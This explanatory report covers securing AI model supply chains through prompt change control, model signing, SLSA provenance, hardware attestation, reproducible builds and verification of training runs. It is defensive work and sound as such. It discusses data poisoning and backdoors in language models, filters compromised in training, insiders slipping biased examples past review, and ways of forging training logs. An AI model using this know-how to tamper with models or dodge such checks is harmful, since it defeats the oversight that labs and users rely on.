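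Even an accurate prompt file may be incomplete. xAI publishes templates, which software fills in before the model receives them. The July update to Grok's code changed the instructions without anyone editing a published template. Prompts for some products may also be missing. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing prompts for its optional characters, including one that instructed a character to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists no character prompts among the repository's contents.

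Users can also try to get a chatbot to recite its prompt, and Mintlify's *System Prompts Leaks* is an unofficial collection of such texts from several companies. These texts are useful leads, but they are weak evidence of what a chatbot's prompt actually contains. When a more expensive version of Grok 4 appeared to refuse to show its prompt, Willison first thought this was deliberate, then learned that it might be a display fault. Another user got a prompt out of it, but Willison warned that the model might have repeated the ordinary Grok 4 prompt from a web search.

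xAI didn't keep its publication up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, gives December 2025 as the repository's last update. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated listing made about a year after xAI created the repository, also puts the last change six months earlier. The prompts might simply have stayed the same for half a year, but Mintlify's collection includes one for Grok 4.2, a later model than any named in the institute's list of the repository's contents. It is more likely that xAI changed its prompts and stopped publishing them.

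Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and xAI had released the system prompts of deployed models. Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes. The published text omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and the practice doesn't cover the service other companies use to build on Claude. An outsider checking ChatGPT's or Gemini's prompt for unapproved lines would have no official text to compare it with.

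### Change control for prompts, filters and routing

Heron's lab could treat the prompt, the filter, its thresholds and the routing rules as one release, with a version number, a hash and a record of who approved it. Serving machines would reject any combination without that record. This would stop someone from avoiding review by editing a live setting directly, unless they could also create the record. The hash should cover the complete prompt after the software has filled in its fixed parts, because a reviewer who sees only the template could miss a change like xAI's in July.

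Automated tests can catch some problems that a reviewer can't predict. Before a new prompt goes live, the lab can ask Heron the same questions under the old and new prompts and compare the answers. If a bad edit sent one answer in 20 off topic, a test with 100 unrelated questions would have a 99.4% chance of revealing it. Such a test would probably have caught the May edit. It would have missed the February edit unless somebody had thought to ask who spreads misinformation. Catching the July problem would have required testing with whole threads, because single questions wouldn't have triggered those posts.

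To test a filter, the lab needs both dangerous requests that the filter should block and ordinary requests that it should allow. With only the dangerous requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The lab should also test what happens when the filter crashes or responds too slowly, because a setting that lets requests through in those cases can leave them unfiltered during an outage. Published research has found that filters can be compromised in training, so a filter's data and weights need the same protection as the main model's.

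In an emergency, the lab could let a single engineer on duty shut a service down or restore the last approved version, but still require a second person to approve any new wording or looser threshold. Skipping another review of the restored version loses little because the lab has already reviewed it. The exception should not extend to every old version. Somebody had presumably once found xAI's outdated instructions acceptable, and if a lab never retires old settings, an intruder can choose from all the ones it has approved.

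## Signing models and recording how they were made

A serving machine can reject unapproved weights or prompts only if it can check an approval that an intruder can't forge. A digital signature provides that approval for a single file. But a released model consists of many files, and signing them doesn't record which data and code produced them. Engineers have borrowed tools from ordinary software both for signing many files together and for recording how they were made.

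### Signing a model step by step

Suppose Heron's release folder holds 30 weight files, a settings file and a tokenizer file for splitting text into tokens. Signing software computes a hash of each file, lists the 32 file names and their hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file beside the model, so the method works with any model format.

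*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest that lists a hash for each file, rather than signing each file separately. If Heron's engineers signed the files separately, an intruder could pair the new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Having a hash for each file also lets several processors share the hashing and lets users check only the files they need.

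Next, the software submits the signature and the manifest's hash to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but that nobody can rewrite undetected. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change. To prove that Heron's entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

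Before loading Heron, a serving machine checks that the signature comes from the expected signer and appears in the log. It then hashes the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. It should refuse to load the model if a file differs, is missing or isn't listed in the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this just before the files are loaded into memory, because somebody could alter the copy on disk after a check at download.

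CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the packaging team changes the file for a legitimate reason, such as rounding the weights, it can sign a new manifest that refers to the old one.

### Sigstore and the cost of signing

Older signing methods require developers to guard a private key for years. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found signatures of this kind on fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face. Chaudhuri and colleagues think the likely reason is the effort of managing keys.

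Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. A release engineer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and software on the engineer's machine creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the engineer's login. The software signs the manifest with the private key, Sigstore's log records the signature, and the engineer no longer needs the key. Users can check the signature years later because the log shows that the engineer signed while the certificate was valid.

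The old private key would be useless to a thief, but one who could log in as the engineer could get a new certificate and sign anything. The lab could discover the theft by watching the log for signatures that its staff didn't make, although some users might already have installed the thief's model. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect misuse rather than prevent it. The log also makes it riskier to secretly give one customer a different version of a downloadable model, because that version would need its own public entry.

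The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a model-signing project that works with either Sigstore or traditional keys. CoSAI recommends the project's format and reports that NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. The recommendation is less independent than it looks, because Mihai Maruseac of Google edited the CoSAI paper and co-wrote the other two works cited here.

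Hashing and signing a finished model takes fairly little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, took about 1.5 seconds. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 2,276 gigabytes, took just over 32 minutes. Signing added only about half a second, and hashing slowed sharply once the files no longer fit in the machine's memory.

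CoSAI overstates one benefit when it argues that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If Heron harmed somebody, a valid signature would help to prove which company had released it. CoSAI rightly concedes that a signature doesn't guarantee that a model performs well or fairly. A signature also doesn't show how the lab made the model, which requires a different kind of record.

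### What a provenance statement contains

A lab can sign any claim about a model, including a test score or an account of how it trained the model. CoSAI calls this the claimant model. The signature proves who made the claim, and each user decides whether to believe the signer. A signed claim can still be false, but the signer can't easily deny making it.

SLSA defines a standard format for provenance statements, which are claims about how a build happened. The build platform, meaning the system that runs the job and everyone who can influence it, writes the statement and ideally signs it. The table lists the format's main fields, with invented entries for a post-training run on Heron.

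| Field | What it records | Entry for Heron | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and hash of each output | New weights and their hash | Compare the hash with the file in hand |
| buildType | The kind of job, which determines how to read the other fields | Post-training run, version 4 | Compare with the expected kind |
| externalParameters | Choices made by whoever started the job | Code repository, branch and dataset name | Compare each with an approved value and reject anything unfamiliar |
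| internalParameters | Settings chosen by the build platform | Machine type | Consult when debugging; no check needed |
| resolvedDependencies | Files the job fetched, preferably with hashes | Starting checkpoint, example answers, training library | Check as far as possible, since the list may be incomplete |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the job | The lab's main training cluster | Accept only platforms on a trusted list |
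| metadata | Job number, start time and finish time | Run 8812, March 3 to 9 | Find the matching logs |
| byproducts | Other files worth keeping | Training logs | Keep for investigators |

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because the person who started the job chose them. Suppose an intruder starts Heron's official training job but points it at a copy of the code repository that contains a malicious change. The platform would sign an accurate statement that names the copied repository. The signature would pass, and only comparing that name with the correct one would expose the substitution.

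### The SLSA levels

A provenance statement is only as reliable as the system that produced it, so SLSA grades that system. SLSA (2025) announced the current specification, version 1.2, in November 2025. It has a build track and a new source track, which covers how people write, review and manage code.

| Level | What it requires | Main threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The platform automatically writes a provenance statement, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong version |
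| Build L2 | A hosted platform, rather than somebody's own workstation, writes and signs the statement | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | Developers keep the code in a version control system | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source L2 | The system preserves the full history and records who made each change and when | Rewriting the history to hide a change |
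| Source L3 | The system enforces the organization's own rules, such as required tests | Skipping those rules |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to protected code | One person adding malicious code alone |

SLSA's *Build*, the overview of the build track, says that forging a statement at Build L2 may be easy. It would have to be done deliberately, though, which deters people who could lose their jobs over it. At Build L3, a forger would have to find and exploit a weakness in the platform, which the overview describes as beyond most attackers.

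The same overview lists insiders among the threats that Build L3 addresses, but the section on SLSA's verification steps says the level doesn't cover a malicious insider at the build platform. The two passages refer to different insiders. Build L3 restrains an engineer who uses the platform, but an administrator who runs the platform could still alter it. When a small open-source project builds on GitHub's machines, those administrators work for GitHub. A frontier lab that runs its own cluster employs both the engineers and the administrators, so it has to separate their duties and monitor the administrators.

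Source L4 is awkward for labs where AI writes much of the code. SLSA counts only humans as trusted people, so the number of reviewers a change needs depends on who submits it. Two people must review a change that an AI agent submits from its own account, but if an engineer submits the agent's code under her own name, one other reviewer is enough, even if neither of them fully understands the code. SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence the robot's identity and code, so an AI agent that follows whatever instructions it reads shouldn't qualify.

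Even two careful people may approve a malicious change that looks harmless. SLSA lists this among the threats it doesn't currently address, along with reviewers who approve changes without reading them and pairs of trusted people who collude.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Provenance is only protective if something checks it. Google does this automatically for its own software. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls which programs can run on Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's production machines.

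Suppose a Google engineer changes a program that sorts email. Under the policies Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, several people have to review and approve the new code. An approved build system, hardened against tampering, then assembles the program and records all the source code it used. When the engineer tries to put the program into production, BAB checks the record against the policy. If the engineer had built the program on a laptop or skipped the review, the check would fail and the program wouldn't run.

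BAB also prevents one person from changing a job's configuration alone. A similar rule for AI services could cover system prompts and filter thresholds.

Google created BAB to deal with insiders, reasoning that a growing company is increasingly likely to employ somebody who would tamper with code. It also limits what an outsider can do after taking over an employee's computer. Google tightened the requirements in stages over about a decade, and its build service signed provenance by default, so most teams didn't have to change how they worked. In 2021 it published the approach as SLSA. This account comes from Google itself, but it is good evidence that a very large company can make provenance a condition of running software.

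Signed provenance has been harder to adopt for models. In 2024, Google was still rolling it out, starting with a record that links each model to the account that trained it. Google expects to use that record to detect an insider who overwrites a model's weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the higher build levels particularly difficult to achieve for models.

### Where training fits the software rules badly

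An ordinary build might finish in ten minutes without anyone touching it, but engineers often intervene in a training run that lasts for weeks. Build L3 allows outside influence on a running build only if the provenance statement lists it as an external parameter, so the lab would have to record every intervention. It could also treat the run as a series of separate builds, each starting from a signed checkpoint. That would produce more statements, but each one would be easier to check.

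Checkpoints also need protection because, if a run crashes, an attacker could corrupt the latest one before the run resumes. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint to prevent this, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the feature is off by default because signing such large files causes delays. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for the largest Llama model, hashing 140 gigabytes of weights would take about two minutes. If Heron's run saved a checkpoint every hour for 60 days, the hashing would add up to about 48 hours. Other machines could do most of it while training continued, so the extra work seems acceptable for a lab that takes tampering seriously.

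Datasets are a bigger problem because Build L3 requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best-effort list of fetched files and their hashes. That makes sense for ordinary software, whose behavior depends mainly on its source code, but Heron's behavior depends at least as much on its data. A statement could meet Build L3 while naming the dataset without giving its hash, which would leave unclear which version Heron had learned from. A lab should therefore require dataset hashes even though SLSA doesn't.

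Somebody also has to collect this information, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three methods:

- The lab can add recording to the software libraries that load data and save checkpoints. This misses any program that reads or writes files another way.
- It can search low-level logs of every file access. These are comprehensive, but it is hard to work out which dataset or model each entry refers to.
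- It can run every job in a sandbox that blocks access to any file the job didn't declare in advance. This gives the best record, but everyone in the company has to use the sandbox.

The lab must also decide how much detail to record. It could record only a dataset's location, or record every document in a form that lets someone check later whether the dataset contained a particular one. Some sources, such as a database that changes constantly as people use it, have no stable version to record unless the lab saves a copy.

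Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to keep a detailed record without publishing the data. The lab would publish a short value, called a commitment, computed from the whole dataset. The lab could later prove that a given document was or wasn't in that dataset without revealing anything else about it. If researchers discovered a poisoned web page, Heron's lab could reliably tell customers whether the dataset included it. The commitment wouldn't prove that the lab had trained Heron only on that dataset. Researchers have built proofs of training that keep the data private, but as of 2025 none had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

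Human feedback is harder still to vouch for. The lab can hash the file of ratings used to train Heron and record which system collected them, but the hash doesn't show that a rater was honest or even read the answers. During reinforcement learning, Heron writes many of its own training examples, so nobody can list them when the job starts. The lab could save those answers and their scores and list them among the byproducts, so that investigators could at least search them.

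### How hardware attestation works

Everything so far depends on the build platform writing accurate records, and a dishonest administrator could alter the platform. Hardware attestation reduces this risk by having a processor report which software is running. For Heron's data-cleaning job, it might work like this:

1. The processor sets aside protected memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't read or change.
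2. As the job loads into this memory, the processor hashes the firmware, the operating system and the cleaning program.
3. A checking system elsewhere sends the processor a random number.
4. The processor puts the hashes and the random number in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The checking system verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
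6. If everything matches, the checking system gives the job the credentials it needs to read the data.

The cleaning program can also create its own key pair inside the protected memory and include the public key in the report. Anyone who later receives a record signed with the private key then knows that the record came from the approved program on a genuine chip. The same steps can work for a machine that serves a model.

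Attestation doesn't show that the approved program is any good. If an engineer wrote a filter that lets one kind of poison through, and the lab approved it, the processor would correctly report that the approved filter was running. The lab also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Atlas

*Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs, combines hardware attestation with provenance statements and a transparency log. Intel sells processors that support hardware attestation. The system is mainly intended for developers who rent computers or download models and data from others, and it assumes that the cloud provider, the download site or even the producer of a dataset may be dishonest.

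If Heron's lab used Atlas, the cleaning job would hash the raw data and the cleaned data, then sign a record of the work with its protected key. The post-training job would check that record before reading the cleaned data, and include that record's hash in its own signed record. The records would therefore form a chain from the raw data to the released model. The log would store the records along with the hashes of approved software and files.

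An auditor could start from Heron's final weights and follow the chain backward. If an employee of the cloud company had replaced the cleaned dataset between the two jobs, its hash wouldn't match the record. If the employee had altered the cleaning program, the processor's report would contain the wrong hash. Skipping a job would leave a gap in the chain.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on two small projects. In one, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. In the other, they fine-tuned two versions of a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, each based on a different model with about two billion parameters. The system slowed training by less than 8% in every test, and storing earlier results cut checking time by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary and plan more extensive ones.

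The 8% figure is a poor guide to the overhead Atlas would add at a frontier lab, because the prototype relies on a feature of Intel's general-purpose processors and such a lab trains on thousands of specialized chips. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge gaps in attestation for GPUs and leave training across several protected machines to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which matter to a lab worried about foreign intelligence services or its own data center staff.

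SLSA's draft Build Environment track is also meant to detect tampering with core components of the environment where a build runs.

### "Signed by the official pipeline, therefore safe to run"

People often treat an official signature as evidence that software is safe. The argument needs four premises:

1. The official pipeline signed this exact file.
2. The pipeline built it from the official code and data.
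3. Authorized people reviewed every change to that code and data.
4. The changes they approved were harmless.

Checking a signature and a hash shows only whether the pipeline signed this file. To learn whether the pipeline used the official code and data, a user has to compare the fields of a provenance statement with the expected values. SLSA's source track and two-person rules provide evidence that changes were reviewed, at least for code, but SLSA does not test whether the approved changes were harmless.

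In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a malicious release built from the wrong source carried a genuine signature. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, summarizes the company's explanation that the attacker had pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository. SLSA lists this kind of attack as a threat, and its remedy is to compare the source location in the provenance statement with the official one. This comparison would have exposed the release if it had come with an accurate statement and users had checked it.

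The comparison might not have stopped this attacker, who had an owner's access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker might have removed the protections on the official repository and put the malicious code there instead. The source location would then have been correct, and the weak point would have been the review. SLSA describes a similar case in which an administrator turns off a rule, adds code and turns the rule back on. It advises users not to trust a code-hosting system's claims unless the system can prevent or detect such abuse.

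An insider can defeat the argument without breaking any rule about records, because only the assumption that approved changes are harmless has to fail. Suppose a bribed data engineer adds example answers that favor one company's products. She submits the file from her own account, and a colleague reads a sample, sees nothing wrong and approves the file. The training platform hashes the file, lists it in the provenance statement and signs the statement. Heron still learns to promote the company's products, even though the signature, the source and the review are all in order.

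That assumption is weaker for models than for ordinary software. A careful reviewer has a reasonable chance of spotting malicious code, but may see nothing wrong with poisoned examples like those from the Phantom Transfer experiments. The assumption is weaker still if the lab's own leaders order the change. SLSA says that its controls can't directly stop a producer who intends harm, and suggests that users consider whether the producer has enough legal or reputational reasons to behave well.

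### What the records are still good for

A record of a harmful change can help even if it didn't prevent the change. Suppose customers notice that the latest version of Heron promotes one company's products. If its provenance lists 40 datasets, and 37 of them also went into the previous version, investigators can start with the other three. They can look up who added and approved each one and which other models used it. Without the records, they would have to search all the data and might never learn which other models to withdraw. CoSAI expects auditors to use signed claims to trace a biased model back to the data or pipeline step that caused the bias.

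Records can also discourage an attack by someone like a bribed engineer, who knows that a signed statement connects her account to the file and that she can't quietly delete the statement. But the threat of dismissal or prosecution means little to a foreign intelligence officer. An intruder who uses a stolen account may even welcome the record, because it points to the account's owner. Investigators should treat the name in a provenance statement as a lead and check it against login records and the device used.

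Somebody also has to read the records promptly, which apparently didn't happen with ByteDance's login records. A lab could have software compare each new model's provenance with the previous model's and alert staff to unexpected differences. SLSA suggests this as one way to check updates.

Finally, the lab has to keep the data as well as the hashes. A hash can confirm whether a copy of a dataset is genuine, but if Heron's engineers delete an old dataset to save space and no copy survives, investigators can't use the hash to recover the text or find out what was wrong with it.

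## Reproducible builds and repeatable training

Someone who doubts a provenance statement can repeat the work from the same inputs and see whether the result matches. Developers now do this for much ordinary software, but if Heron's lab trained the model twice, it would probably get different weights.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

People write and review source code, but computers run the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from it. Anyone who approves a program after reading its source is therefore also relying on the compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued that no amount of reading source code can establish trust in a program if the compiler is compromised.

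Thompson described how he altered a compiler to add a secret password to Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove both from the source. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the source of the login program or the compiler, yet every new compiler would still contain the changes. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have done the same with any program that handles other programs, or even with a chip's low-level instructions.

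David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* collects later cases of compromised programming tools. In 2015, for example, developers unknowingly used a counterfeit copy of Apple's tools, which by one estimate put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Reviewing the developers' own source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

Wheeler also developed a test for Thompson's kind of alteration, building on an idea of Henry Spencer's. Suppose Heron's engineers distrust a compiler but have its source code. In diverse double-compiling, they bring in a second compiler from a different developer and take three steps:

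1. They compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, which gives them a new compiler.
2. They use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. They compare the resulting file, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The new compiler from step 1 will have different machine code from the suspect one, because compilers translate in different ways. But if both follow the same source, they should turn any given program into identical machine code. The file from step 2 should therefore match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains something that isn't in its source, the files will differ. This is the simplest case, in which the compiler can build itself. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extends the test to compilers that need another compiler to build them.

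The test assumes that the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input. It also assumes that nothing hidden in the second compiler, or in the machine and tools that run the test, affects this comparison. The second compiler can be slow, faulty or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler argues that this limited trust is much easier to accept than complete trust in one compiler, because the defender chooses the second compiler, can choose it after the attack, and could even write it.

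Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose. Other developers have since applied it to GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a safe starting point for building a whole operating system. They rebuilt it with three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three setups shared so much software.

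If there is a match, reviewers can judge the compiler by its source, but they still have to read that source. Wheeler mentions a Microsoft compiler that in 2016 was quietly adding data-reporting code to the programs it built. His test wouldn't typically catch that sort of behavior.

### What agreement between builders shows

Comparing rebuilt files can protect other programs as well as compilers, and a project called Reproducible Builds promotes the practice. Under its *Definitions*, a build is reproducible only if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished artifacts. Many builds fail this test at first for mundane reasons, such as recording the current date or writing files in a varying order. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that the team behind the programming language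 Go had to eliminate ten sources of variation. Andrew Ayer has since independently checked more than 2,672 builds of Go's tools, and every one matched.

Suppose five organizations build the same release and four get the same hash. The fifth may have made a mistake, or somebody may have tampered with its system. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* treats any such deviation as suspect. If all five hashes match, an attacker who altered the program must have altered it on all five systems, or in something they share, such as the source code or the compiler. A signature gives less assurance, because it depends on a single pipeline.

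Reproducible builds would have helped against some of the attacks on ordinary software. Because the SolarWinds intruders changed the program during the build, a rebuild on a clean, separate system would not have matched the released version. Rebuilding LiteLLM's October release from the real repository would also have revealed a difference if LiteLLM's builds were reproducible, but somebody would have had to do this before users installed the package to protect them. If the attacker had put the malicious code in the official repository, every honest rebuild would have included it.

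Linux distributions are moving toward routinely checking that packages are reproducible. Reproducible Builds (2026) announced that Debian would ship reproducible packages from its "forky" release onward, and a later report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a way to make a Debian system install only packages that have passed a reproducibility check. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) argues that there are still too few independent builders and that the checkers' own software should also be reproducible.

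### Why two training runs give different weights

Most training software stores numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can store are eight apart, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change the answer:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
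- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

Training a model involves an enormous number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and combines their subtotals. A different type or number of GPUs may split the sum differently. In some programs, processors add their subtotals to a running total as they finish, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change between runs on the same machine.

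The same prompt can also produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the service running the model is. The service usually handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can determine how the software divides its sums. New software can change the order of the additions too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform.

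The differences begin in the last few digits but can grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. Lower precision makes this worse. When Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, moved a language model from two GPUs to four, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with the more usual 16-bit ones.

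If an outsider repeated Heron's training and got a different hash, the mismatch would therefore prove nothing, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. But the paper also suggests dividing the pipeline so that auditors can repeat the predictable steps, such as preparing data and rounding the finished weights, and compare ordinary hashes. Only the training would then need another kind of evidence. The predictable steps seem a sensible place for a lab to start, since repeating them costs far less than repeating the training.

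### Training that repeats exactly

Researchers have recently made training itself much more repeatable. The slowdown depends largely on how much the hardware can change without affecting the result. Rhyner and colleagues list Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, as giving identical results on repeated runs while taking about 2% longer, but only if the number and type of GPUs stay the same. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software for answering users' requests that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch, but takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the system used to train DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic end to end, so at least one major developer has found this worth doing.

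Those systems fix the order of each sum, whereas Rhyner and colleagues make the order irrelevant. They train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold their sum without rounding, and an exact sum is the same in any order. Their software recomputes a total more carefully if it can't confirm that the total is exact. In 200 steps of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights. On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the method took 12% to 77% longer than ordinary 4-bit training. Two hundred steps is a short test, though, and a frontier lab would want to see the method work over a full training run.

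The closest thing to a reproducible build of a language model is OPEN-1B, from Gensyn, a company that works on spreading training across untrusted machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about a month. They fixed the order of the data and the order of addition within every sum, and published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps. They also released the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

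An auditor can replay any step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and check that the result matches the published hash. One such computer couldn't replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Somebody would have to coordinate the volunteers, because if they chose steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step.

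Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training takes about five times as long as well-optimized PyTorch. That figure excludes hashing, which the real run did at every step. With hashing included, their measurements imply that the run was nearly seven times slower. At that rate, a 60-day training run would take more than a year. They expect faster hashing to remove much of the extra time.

They also say the arithmetic library is proprietary. If auditors can run it but can't inspect it or write their own version, they face Thompson's problem again, because a compromised library could give every user the same wrong answer. A second library, written by someone else to the same rules, would make agreement between auditors much more convincing.

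### Checking a run without repeating all of it

Most labs won't accept a fivefold slowdown, and no outside auditor could afford to repeat a frontier training run. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that takes less time and money to obtain.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. A third party, such as a regulator, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next few updates and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Rounding can make the two differ even when the trainer is honest, so the verifier has to accept any result within a set distance of the logged checkpoint, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains. This tolerance is the method's weakness, because a dishonest trainer can exploit it. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers that forged logs or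 showed that the checks fail, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A newer method, *OVIG* (2026), compares weight updates rather than the weights themselves, and bases its tolerance on measurements of honest variation. Its usefulness will depend on how far a forger can deviate without exceeding that tolerance.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 proof of training data relies on the fact that, for a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well. If Heron's log lists a batch of text just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should do especially well on that batch. Checking for this effect defeats several known forgeries of proof-of-learning, but Srivastava and colleagues caution that models may not always show it. Extra data is a more serious problem. If the lab trains Heron on everything in the log plus some poisoned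 text, the listed batches still show the effect. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method couldn't reliably detect such additions. Since a backdoor can take so few documents, the method is a poor defense against poisoning.

Liu and Sharma's system takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed record. A program running beside the training job picks about 1% of updates at random and replays them. If 100 updates didn't follow the declared procedure, checks at that rate would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 500 bad updates the chance would be over 99%. A single bad update would have only a 1% chance of being replayed. Liu and Sharma tested the system with undeclared data spread evenly over the run, which favors detection. The system also depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate the program that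 signs the record. The current version protects that program by scrambling its code, but a determined expert with full control of the machine might get around this.

Under optimistic verification, people accept a run unless somebody challenges it. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor with different GPUs can copy those choices and should get identical weights. Both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree like the one in a transparency log. If their final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first disagreement, which takes only about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the disputed part, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run.

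*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each snapshot. The snapshots could also help against tampering, because an insider who edits the lab's records couldn't easily edit the snapshots on the chips. But the design has open problems, and Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of existing chips may lack the necessary security features.

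A cryptographic proof would require much less trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a lab can convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that proofs of training cover each update, using data and weights that the lab has committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples and reveals little more than short digests. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that a proof of training effectively discloses the training method, which many labs consider a trade secret.

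The main obstacle to proving training steps is speed. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model on 16 images. At that rate, a single machine would need more than three years to prove as many steps as OPEN-1B's training took, even if each step were that small. *zkDL* (2023) describes a faster system, which takes under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma. However, a frontier model is many thousands of times larger.

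Hardware attestation takes far less computation than repeating the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security. A security chip on the server records hashes of the system's software, the training code and the data, then binds them to the finished weights in a certificate. The demonstration covers only fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, and runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data or models. The first claim is inaccurate, because a hash of poisoned data is as valid as any other hash.

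| Method | Record | Who checks | Largest model tested | Cost | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots (Shavit) | Weights saved by chips; developer's training record | Government or international inspectors | None; a design only | Not measured; needs secure chips and inspections | Inspectors can track all the important chips |
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data and settings | A third party, such as a regulator | Small image models | Frequent checkpoints, which need a lot of storage | Forged logs fall outside the tolerance |
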